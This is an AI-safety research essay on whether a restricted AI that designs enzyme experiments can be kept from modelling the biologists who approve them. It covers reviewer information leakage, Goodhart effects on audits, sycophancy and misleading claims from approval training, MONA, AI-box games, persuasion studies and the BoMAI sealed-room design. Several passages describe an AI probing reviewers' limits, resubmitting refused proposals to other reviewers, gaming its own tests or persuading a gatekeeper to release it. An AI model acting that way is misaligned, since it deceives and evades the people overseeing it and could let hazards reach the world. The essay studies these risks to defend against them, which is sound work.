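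Choosing which proposals to examine closely can also leak information. If the biologist sends some proposals to a colleague for a second opinion, and the AI can see which ones, it learns what worried the biologist even when both reviewers approve. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) studies a comparable case, in which an organisation watches which audits take place and tries to work out who reported it.

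One defence is to choose some audits at random, so that no single audit proves that anybody made a report. Richter and Kusner require that any one report change the probability of any pattern of audits by no more than a small amount, δ. They prove that audits chosen this way can do better than purely random ones by at most δ. If a laboratory hid its second opinions with the same method, strong protection for the biologist would leave the second opinions barely better targeted than random ones.

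### What the AI keeps after a session

An AI may retain what it learns about its reviewers for a single session or for as long as it exists. During a session, it can use anything in its context (the text and data it has at hand), but it loses this when the session ends unless it can save notes. Training changes the AI's weights, or parameters, so what it learns that way carries over to every later session and every copy.

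An AI can learn a good deal about a person without any change to its weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studied a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. The transformer had to predict a person's next choice between two options from examples of that person's choices. When it was given only the choices, its predictions for some new people stayed wrong however many examples it had. When it was also given the time each choice took, it could adapt correctly to people unlike any in its training.

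Approvals and refusals could reveal people's preferences even if the AI can't see the timing. The transformer in the proof had a single, simplified layer, which averaged the examples and applied one fixed linear formula to the average. The relationship between people's preferences and their average choices is curved, so no single linear formula can recover everyone's preferences from those averages. Sawarni and colleagues describe a standard statistical method that, given enough choices, recovers a person's preferences from them alone, and a larger network might learn to do something similar.

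Clearing the context between sessions limits how much information from reviews the AI can hold at once. With 40 proposals in a session and 5% of them refused, the decisions carry at most about 11.5 bits, and the AI would start the next session without them. However, scientists want an AI to build on earlier work, so they would probably give it the record of past experiments. If that record includes the AI's old proposals as well as the results, the AI can see which proposals have no results and infer a year of refusals at once.

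Training makes the leakage permanent, and the effect depends on what the developers train the AI to do. If they train it only on measurements, to predict how enzymes behave, it gets little direct reward for learning about the biologist, although the biologist's refusals still affect which enzymes appear in the data. If they reward it for proposals that pass review, they are training it to predict the biologist. Chatbot developers deliberately do something similar when they train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the first model scores highly.

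Temporary leakage becomes permanent if a developer keeps session logs and later trains the AI on them. The developer can easily delete a log before training, but deleting it afterwards does not undo the leak.

### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

An AI can learn how an experiment came out from result feedback, and what people think of its plan or reasoning from process feedback. Whether an enzyme digests plastic doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a comment that the experiment was poorly designed depends on somebody's idea of good design.

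Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, discussed this difference with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in February 2021. Shah began by arguing that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, not on where its feedback comes from. An AI trained to do physics would then learn little about people even if people trained it. Garrabrant replied that human oversight of an AI's reasoning carries some information about the overseers, even when the task has nothing to do with people.

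Shah came to agree, at least provisionally. Shah said that results can be fairly independent of people, but nobody has a neat, impersonal account of how to judge a line of reasoning, so feedback on reasoning will contain a lot of information about whoever gives it. Shah suggested that process feedback would give a physics AI ten times as much information about people, but said the ten was made up. For an AI that worked in sales or marketing, Shah thought the increase might be about 1%, since such an AI would have to learn about people anyway. Neither figure is a measurement, but the contrast makes sense because process feedback adds proportionally most to an AI that would otherwise learn almost nothing about people, which is what a restricted AI is supposed to be.

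Garrabrant used mutual information as a rough test of whether a system models people, without claiming it was the right measure. An audience member suggested refining the test to count only the information that remains once physics and other background facts are known. This refined version is close to the conditional measure for the biologist's decisions.

Withholding process feedback is also risky, because an AI that learns only from results has to find its own way of reasoning. Both researchers recognised that this could make its methods strange and hard for people to understand. Garrabrant considered the two dangers different in kind and wanted researchers to study both. Shah still thought good oversight was much more likely to succeed than keeping the AI ignorant of people, and would not have put resources into the latter.

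A laboratory that reviews experiments can't avoid process feedback altogether. It can withhold its opinions of the AI's reasoning, but when the biologist refuses variant seventeen, there is no result to report, so the AI can learn only what the biologist thought of the plan.

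## Whether an AI that knows its reviewers can still be checked by them

After a year of refusals and comments, the AI may know quite a lot about the biologist, including what they usually check. This could make the biologist's approval less reliable, because a proposal might be sound only in the parts the AI expects them to check.

### The independent-audit argument

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't certain it is safe, so they first run it in a sealed test environment on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger invented cities. Each time, the AI produces a sensible-looking network and supports it with figures and arguments. The developers must then decide whether to give the AI the real city's data and build what it proposes.

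Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the AI had no model of humans. If such an AI's design looks good, that is probably because it is good, since the AI knows about transport but not about what impresses people. An AI with a model of humans could also produce a design that looks good because it suits the inspectors. If making a design look good is easier than making it good, the inspectors' approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independence between the AI's work and the audit.

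Suppose half of the enzyme experiments the AI proposes are sound, and the biologist approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. About 82% of the approved experiments are then sound. If the AI knew the biologist well enough to get 60% of its unsound experiments approved, only 60% of all approved experiments would be sound. The biologist would also approve 75% of all proposals instead of 55%, and might conclude that the AI had improved.

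But ignorance could also make the AI a worse scientist. If only a fifth of an ignorant AI's experiments were sound, and the biologist still caught 80% of the unsound ones, about 53% of those that passed would be sound. The laboratory's audit would be more independent, but its experiments would be slightly worse.

### Goodhart's law

The audit argument is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody aims at it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to an exam, where the mark of a student who practises on past papers partly reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

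As a simple model, suppose the AI drafts 100 experiments, predicts perfectly how much the biologist will like each one, and submits the one the biologist will like most. The biologist's opinion of a draft is the sum of its scientific quality and its surface appeal, which vary independently along bell curves of the same width. On average, the submitted draft will be about 1.8 standard deviations better in quality than a typical one, compared with about 2.5 if the AI had chosen on quality alone.

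If the AI learns to vary appeal three times as widely, the biologist will like the chosen draft more than twice as much, but its quality will be only about 0.8 standard deviations above average. Quality stays above average here because the AI can make a draft more appealing without making it worse. If the AI had to give up quality to gain appeal, for example by leaving out an awkward control experiment, the draft it chose could be worse than a typical one.

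Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish two ways approval can shape an AI. During training, a program repeatedly scores the AI's outputs and adjusts the AI towards whatever scored well. After training, people inspect the finished system and, if they reject it, build another. Even if no version knows anything about the inspectors, they will eventually keep one that passes, and it may have passed because its faults are ones they overlook.

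They consider this second pressure weaker because it acts less often. Choosing one version out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits, while the biologist's thousand decisions could convey up to 286 bits. The second pressure is still a reason for caution if a laboratory keeps rebuilding its AI until the reviewers are happy.

### When the AI has no reason to seek approval

An AI could know its reviewers well without using that knowledge to win their approval. If its developers trained it only to predict how enzymes behave, the biologist's approval would be about as good a sign of a sound experiment as it would be if the AI knew nothing about its reviewers.

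However, an AI could have a reason to seek approval even if its developers never reward approval directly. If they reward it for discovering good enzymes, it can succeed only when somebody runs its experiments, so it needs the biologist to approve them. Developers could reduce this incentive by not scoring refused proposals. But an AI that planned over many rounds would still lose time with each refusal, and one trying to sabotage the work would want approval whatever its training rewarded.

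An AI rewarded for its reviewers' approval is unlikely to stay ignorant of them, because such training teaches it to predict them.

### Evidence from chatbots

Chatbots provide the closest evidence on how seeking approval affects an AI, because developers often train them on people's ratings. This training can make chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they tend to tell people what they want to hear.

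In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

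User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users liked it and the standard tests looked good, so OpenAI went ahead. It had no test for sycophancy at that stage. This is the second of Kumar and Garrabrant's pressures, and here it did damage through a single decision.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test at Meta. They trained a program to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened about once in a thousand messages. The program's average scores for ten earlier models closely tracked how users had reacted to them. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only how much weight they gave to hearts.

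When hearts were given a moderate weight in training, users left 9.7% more of them than for the version that ignored hearts. With a heavier weight, they left 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and models trained with too much weight on hearts would sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers thought the moderate version was a reasonable balance, so some training on approval need not ruin a model.

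Ratings can be especially misleading when people give them before they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers. When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their ratings rose during training but the advice got worse. In one experiment, customers eventually did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the assistant, both the ratings and the advice improved.

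*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on immediate ratings changed what AI assistants told customers. When an assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates changed less than its statements did, which suggests that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it.

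A biologist who reviews an experiment before it runs, like a customer who rates the assistant before the purchase arrives, must judge without seeing the outcome. The laboratory could wait for the results to judge whether an experiment was well designed, but it needs to judge whether the experiment is dangerous before running it.

A better-known study, whose results are now in doubt, used human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then asked people to check the models' answers under a time limit. Once the models were trained this way, people approved more of their answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long story and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

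In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the experiment. The model was usually given too little of the story to answer the question, and the program scoring its answers was given none of it. They repeated one version of the training with the full text, a newer model and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original study shows how often models act on it.

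Chandna and colleagues found that accuracy barely rose above chance when they used the newer model but kept the old cuts to the text. Using the full story therefore made a large difference. This is a reason for laboratories to give reviewers the raw instrument readings as well as the AI's account of them.

### How much of the problem comes from approval

Other studies suggest that approval training is a smaller cause of sycophancy than these results imply. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models at successive stages of training. Models usually learn from a large body of text, then from example conversations, and then from people's preferences. Before the preference stage, the tested models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of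 nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

One of the three measures counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such rates mix up how strongly an objection moves a model with how firmly the model initially held its answer. This could affect some of the nine comparisons, but the other two measures don't rely on changed answers.

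If chatbots learn most of their flattery from human writing and example conversations, a restricted AI would miss most of that training. It would have to learn to flatter from scratch through approval training, and the chatbot studies don't show how quickly that would happen.

People may also reward flattery less than developers fear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. When users had made a mistaken moral claim, the margin was 23.4 points in a collection of votes from an open website, but in a collection designed to capture diverse values, people slightly favored the less agreeable answer. Biologists whose job is to find faults might reward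 agreeableness even less, though nobody in these studies was reviewing experiments.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's question, with no further training. The models became 6.97 percentage points more likely to agree when they should have objected. An earlier conversation also increased this kind of agreement, even when it came from a different person, so the effect did not depend entirely on having information about the user asking the question.

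This is the most direct evidence here that knowing about a person can make an AI less candid with them. But the models already knew a lot about people in general, and the profile only added details about one user. None of these studies compares an AI that knows its judges with an otherwise similar AI that knows almost nothing about people. Researchers could train such a pair on the same science and then check how many of the approved experiments from each were sound.

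### Shah's case for oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their arguments decisive. In the 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, Shah expected oversight to be good enough to stop an AI from manipulating its overseers, even though the AI would learn something about them. Such oversight includes looking for signs of deception inside the AI, testing it in situations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and working out what it would have done in other circumstances. A laboratory could do some of this without the AI learning anything about the reviewers, as long as nobody reacted to the findings in a way the AI could see.

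Shah was the senior author of a later paper that develops one form of oversight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the problem that an AI rewarded for the eventual outcome may find a harmful plan that nobody recognises as harmful. Their method gives the AI a reward for each step:

r = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the step, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The AI gets no reward for what actually happens later, so it has little reason to prepare a trick that takes several steps to work, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

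In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that the AI still has an incentive to influence whoever approves each step, and that their method does not prevent sycophancy in a single answer. The method could also reduce performance somewhat, because the AI would not learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. If an AI proposed an equally strange experiment, a biologist might not be able to tell whether it was a brilliant idea or an attempt at sabotage.

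MONA gives the AI people's opinions of its plans and withholds the outcomes, which is roughly the opposite of what a restricted AI needs. The shopping assistants gave better advice when ratings took outcomes into account, but they had no control over those outcomes. The model that wrote its own tests had some control, and so would an AI that chooses how to measure its enzymes. Rewarding that AI only for results would keep the biologist's opinions out of its training, but it could still cheat by picking a measurement that makes a poor enzyme look good.

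The strange reasoning that Shah and Garrabrant feared from an AI trained only on results would also weaken the audit, because the biologist would have trouble following it. If the biologist understood so little that sound and unsound experiments were equally likely to pass, approval would be no evidence that an experiment was sound, even if the AI knew nothing about the biologist.

Shah thought a restricted AI would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat smarter than people, but more frightening if it were vastly smarter. An AI with goals of its own might want more resources, study the outside world to get them, quickly learn about people and then turn against them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this kind of restriction forever.

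### An easier line to police

Garrabrant's main reply was that it is easier to tell whether an AI is thinking about people at all than to tell whether it is trying to manipulate them. An AI that is honestly trying to satisfy its overseers and one that is trying to fool them would both predict what the overseers will think. Garrabrant suggested that with twenty years of work, researchers might be able to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but saw no hope that they could distinguish honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones in a superintelligent system. Shah agreed that the second task is harder but was much more optimistic about it.

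By then, Garrabrant considered this a stronger reason to avoid human models than those in the 2019 post. It also changes the restriction's purpose. Even if a restricted AI eventually worked out how to model people, its developers might catch it, because it would have no innocent reason to model them.

The line may be less clear than this suggests. An AI could reason about agents in general, without knowing that its overseers are human, and still look for ways to defeat whoever was running it. Both researchers would have forbidden that kind of reasoning, but Garrabrant was unsure whether an AI could do very powerful science without it.

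Reviewing experiments makes it even harder to tell innocent thoughts about people from suspicious ones. Once the AI sees the biologist's refusals, it has an innocent reason to think about the biologist, because predicting the next refusal helps it avoid wasting a proposal. An alarm that went off whenever the AI thought about people would go off during ordinary work, and the developers would again have to judge whether those thoughts were honest.

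## A human gatekeeper who approves each experiment

A laboratory that uses a human gatekeeper accepts that the AI will learn something about its reviewers, and tries to keep the amount small.

In the enzyme project, the AI might begin a round of work by submitting 40 proposals. Each contains a protein sequence, a protocol, a measurement and a short argument for running the experiment. The biologist reads them, looks up suspicious stretches in a toxin database, and approves 38, which technicians then run. At the end of the week the AI receives 38 results, two refusals and whatever the biologist wrote about them. It adds everything to its record of the project, which it reads before proposing the next 40.

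The biologist's decisions and comments can help the AI build a model of humans, and the AI's arguments can influence the biologist. A laboratory can restrict communication in both directions.

### Telling the AI less

The easiest restriction is to stop giving written reasons, which by the earlier estimates carry more than fifty times as much information as the decisions themselves. But without reasons, the AI may repeat its mistakes. If the biologist doesn't tell the AI that part of variant seventeen resembles a toxin, it may put the same part into five more enzymes, and the biologist will have to refuse those too.

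A fixed list of reasons for refusal would help with this. Suppose the biologist can choose from four: resemblance to a known toxin, inadequate containment, a measurement that can't answer the question, and "other". A choice among four carries at most two bits, so a year's 50 refusals would add at most 100 bits to the 286 that the decisions can carry. However, every unfamiliar hazard would go under "other", and the biologist could not suggest a safer version of the experiment.

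The laboratory could also publish a checklist and let the biologist refuse only the experiments it forbids. As with simulatable auditing, the AI could then predict the refusals, so they would reveal nothing about the biologist. But the biologist could not stop a dangerous experiment that the checklist omits. The checklist would also reveal something about the people who wrote it, though only once, and an AI attempting sabotage could study it for gaps.

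Replying to proposals in batches at a fixed hour hides the timing of each decision and makes the biologist harder to probe. Suppose the biologist refuses any enzyme that resembles a toxin too closely, and the AI wants to find the limit. If it got a reply after each proposal, it could halve the range each time, so ten proposals would narrow the limit to one of 1,024 intervals, compared with one of 11 if it had to submit all ten together. But an AI that gets replies once a week can revise its ideas only about 50 times a year, however fast the robots work.

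A stricter laboratory could approve or refuse each batch as a whole. With batches of ten and a 5% chance of the biologist objecting to each proposal, the biologist would refuse about 40% of batches. In a year, the AI would learn at most 97 bits, but the laboratory would lose about 350 experiments that the biologist didn't object to.

Rotating five reviewers would give the AI about 200 decisions from each instead of 1,000 from one. It would learn less about any individual, especially if it couldn't tell them apart. But it could also resubmit a refused proposal to a different reviewer. If every reviewer independently had a 70% chance of refusing a sabotaged proposal, an AI that submitted slightly altered copies to all five would get at least one approved 83% of the time. To prevent this, the laboratory would need to make one reviewer's refusal binding on the others, and somebody would have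 to recognise the altered copies.

Reviewers could instead vote, with the AI seeing only the outcome. If three of these reviewers decided by majority, they would stop 78% of sabotaged proposals. If any one of them could refuse a proposal, they would stop 97%, but the AI would then see the effect of each reviewer's personal dislikes, which a majority vote would often hide. Either way, the laboratory would pay for three reviews instead of one.

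Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, doubts that restricting what an AI is told will achieve much, because a superintelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question and its owners would not know how much they had given away. The bit counts give an upper limit on what the gatekeeper's decisions reveal, but they exclude the experimental results and the description of the problem, which the AI also receives.

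Armstrong has more confidence in restricting what the AI can say, for example to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". An AI that designs experiments can't work within that limit, because specifying one protein of 300 amino acids can take nearly 1,300 bits. A laboratory could still forbid the AI to argue for its proposals, but how much that would help depends on how persuasive its arguments would be.

### The AI-box games

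In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, challenged people who thought they could simply refuse to release a boxed AI. Yudkowsky played the AI in a text chat lasting at least two hours, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The first gatekeeper would have won $10 for keeping the AI in the box, and the second $20, but both let it out. Yudkowsky then played three more games for higher stakes and won one. Gatekeepers had therefore released the AI in three of the five games, the figure Armstrong reports.

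After the second game, Yudkowsky published rules. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time and may not consult anyone, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has offered, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player decides how the test turns out.

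Neither player may reveal more than the result unless both agree, and the logs remain unpublished. Yudkowsky's reason for the rule is that sceptics who read a winning argument would say it would never have worked on them.

Even one release is evidence against the claim that nobody could be talked into releasing the AI, if the gatekeeper was playing seriously. The games are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the release rate would run from about 15% to 95%, but his stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. Without the logs, nobody else can judge whether the arguments would work on a biologist with a real laboratory to protect.

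Justin Corwin later played 26 similar games with no time limit, against people Corwin had approached. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, reports that many but not all of these gatekeepers also released the AI. The sample is larger, but the person playing the AI again chose the opponents.

The games also don't test whether the AI can get a gatekeeper to accept something harmful, which is the danger that matters most in a laboratory. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a dangerous machine has not lost, because the AI is still in its box. The biologist faces this kind of offer, since every proposal is a request to make something. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI could also win by giving a harmful gift, and others with a committee of gatekeepers, but left them for others to try.

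The games also do not show whether keeping an AI ignorant of people would protect a gatekeeper, because the person playing the AI had a lifetime's experience of other people.

### How persuasive current models are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured how well real AI systems persuade people. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had.

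The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

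When the researchers questioned people from the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to protect a laboratory, because an AI would need to keep a biologist persuaded only until the experiment had run.

Covert persuasion seems to be much less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

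Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the effects measured in studies have not appeared in the real world.

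A gatekeeper has less of this protection. The biologist's job is to read the AI's case for each experiment, so the AI always has a reader and the subject always comes up. That makes the open conversation the closer comparison, though changing someone's view of an economic policy is a different task from getting a biologist to overlook a toxin.

### Whether an AI ignorant of people could persuade a gatekeeper

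The models in these experiments had all learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody has run the same tests on a system that has never seen a human conversation. The best available clue to whether such a system could persuade people is how the existing models did it. Much of their persuasiveness seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly.

In one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

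The number of claims predicted each kind of persuader's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing false claims.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations meant to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI had much less effect when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When it could offer facts and counterarguments but was not told to persuade, belief still fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably different from the usual effect.

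These results pose a difficulty for the idea of a restricted AI. A system trained on biochemistry could make 37 technical claims about an enzyme without knowing anything about the biologist, and some of the claims could be false. The biologist would be better able to check them than a member of the public discussing economic policy would be to check claims about that, but might know less than the AI about a protein nobody has made before.

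However, knowledge of people may have helped the models in ways these experiments didn't isolate. The models wrote fluent English and could respond to whatever doubts a person expressed. Hackenburg and colleagues also told them to rely on information because earlier research on people had found that this worked best. A restricted AI would have to discover such things for itself, and a gatekeeper's approvals would help.

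LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that models trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than models without that training. Those models started with broad knowledge of people, so the figure doesn't show how persuasive a restricted AI would become by learning from the gatekeeper's approvals.

Warning the biologist that the AI may be trying to persuade them might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent made AI less persuasive, and one form of disclosure did so on all 60 policy questions tested. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

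The case of the slowed-down AI suggests a more direct precaution, limiting how much the AI can write. If it attached a 300-word argument to each of 40 proposals a week, the biologist would have 12,000 words to read. A 50-word limit would cut that to 2,000. But the biologist needs some explanation to judge whether an experiment makes sense, and a misleading experiment may be easier to spot when the AI has to justify it at length.

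Armstrong suggests that people pick some of the AI's answers at random, after it has given them, and test those exhaustively. This check doesn't depend on people resisting the AI's arguments. A laboratory could do the same with approved proposals, and nothing would leak if the AI never learned which ones were tested or what the testers found. If 1,000 random tests found no faults, the laboratory could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of proposals had faults the tests could detect. But if only one of 10,000 proposals was sabotaged, testing 1,000 of them would miss it nine times out of ten.

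### Sealing the gatekeeper in with the AI

Menus and delayed replies limit what an AI can learn about its gatekeeper. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) instead describes a design that lets the AI learn whatever it can about a human operator, but gives it no reward for using that knowledge to affect the outside world.

In the Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) design, the AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps, and the AI chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward for the current episode only.

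The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step earns zero reward. Nothing the operator does outside can therefore change the rewards for that episode. An AI that understood this would gain nothing by persuading the operator to release it or help it seize power.

The room has to be extremely well sealed, or the operator could affect the outside world during an episode. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass chamber inside layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with explosives that destroy the setup if air enters the vacuum. They think a nation or a large company could afford it.

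A harder problem is that the AI might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator enters. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, both theories would fit the AI's experience equally well. An AI that settled on the first theory could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Before it has seen any evidence, the weight it gives to a theory is proportional to

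β^ℓ

where ℓ is the amount of memory the theory may use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller β is, the more heavily the AI penalises theories that use a lot of memory. A theory in which events outside affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

They prove that the probability that the AI eventually settles permanently on theories that give it no reason to interfere with the outside world approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The proof assumes that the true theory of the AI's surroundings is among those it considers, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate theory that does give the AI a reason to interfere needs more memory than the true one. They offer only preliminary evidence for the last assumption. In a comparison of AI programs, those built for larger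 simulated environments tended to use more memory.

Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because the AI would have to simulate the entire world, along with a vast number of alternatives, to be sure of including the true theory. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable" but hope that developers of practical systems could borrow its safety features. The proof also covers only what happens eventually. They argue informally that, in the early period, the AI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world.

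If a laboratory used something like BoMAI to design enzymes, the operator would have to reward each plan before anyone could run it. The AI would therefore do best by producing plans that look good to the operator, and over many episodes it could learn a lot about what its operators like. Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI might deceive its operators, but don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the fault and try again. That is reasonable for a bad mathematical argument, but a bad biology experiment could hurt somebody before anyone discovered the fault.

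BoMAI would remove one motive for sabotage. But an AI with no interest in the outside world would also have no reason to prevent an accident there, unless the operator was likely to notice the hazard and lower the reward. Cohen and colleagues say that having a person in the loop "is not a safety measure" in their design, where the operator's role is to score work that no program can score. Someone else would still have to check the plan for hazards after it left the room.

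## Intermediaries who hide the reviewers from the AI

A laboratory could have reviewers outside the sealed room read everything BoMAI proposes, while an intermediary stops the AI from seeing how they react. Scientists call this kind of concealment blinding, though they normally use it to protect an experiment's results rather than the people running it.

### Clever Hans and the double-blind trial

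Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed able to read, add and tell the date, and answered questions by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing him in 1904 with numbers on cards. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Questioners bent forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when he reached the right number, which stopped him. They did this without meaning to. Spectators who didn't know about the movements never noticed Pfungst making them.

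Hans couldn't get the number from a questioner who didn't know it or whom he couldn't see. A laboratory can keep its technicians ignorant, because they can run an experiment without knowing what the AI is looking for. Reviewers have to know enough to recognise hazards, so the laboratory has to hide them from the AI instead.

Partial blinders worked badly. Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 tests with a smaller pair, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly, not far below the 82% he got when he could plainly see the questioner. In another series, Hans named the right weekday for four of 14 dates, and his keeper, who happened to be standing there, knew the answers to all four.

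A double-blind medical trial hides who is getting the treatment, usually from both the patients and the staff who treat or assess them. Patients who know they have the new drug may report feeling better, and assessors who know may score doubtful cases generously. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. Unblinded assessors made the odds ratio, a standard measure of a treatment's effect, about 14% more favourable. The evidence for blinding patients and doctors was weaker.

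"Double-blind" is a vague term. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cites a survey of 200 trials described as double-blind, in which 18 different combinations of people had been blinded. It advises authors to state exactly whom they blinded. A laboratory that hides its reviewers from an AI needs to be just as exact, because an intermediary can be placed at several points in the loop.

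### Where the intermediary stands

A technician could carry out approved experiments without knowing their purpose. In the enzyme project, the technician would get numbered tubes and a list of steps, the biologist would know what the tubes were for, and the AI would receive the readings. A technician who knew that the AI had rated variant twelve as promising might repeat a disappointing measurement of it but not of the other variants. The AI could then infer from the repeats what people expected of its work.

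Blinding the technician would probably improve the science too. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) found in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* that few life-science studies use blinding, and that those without it tend to report larger effects. *Reporting animal research*, a guide to describing animal experiments, notes that blinding can take more staff.

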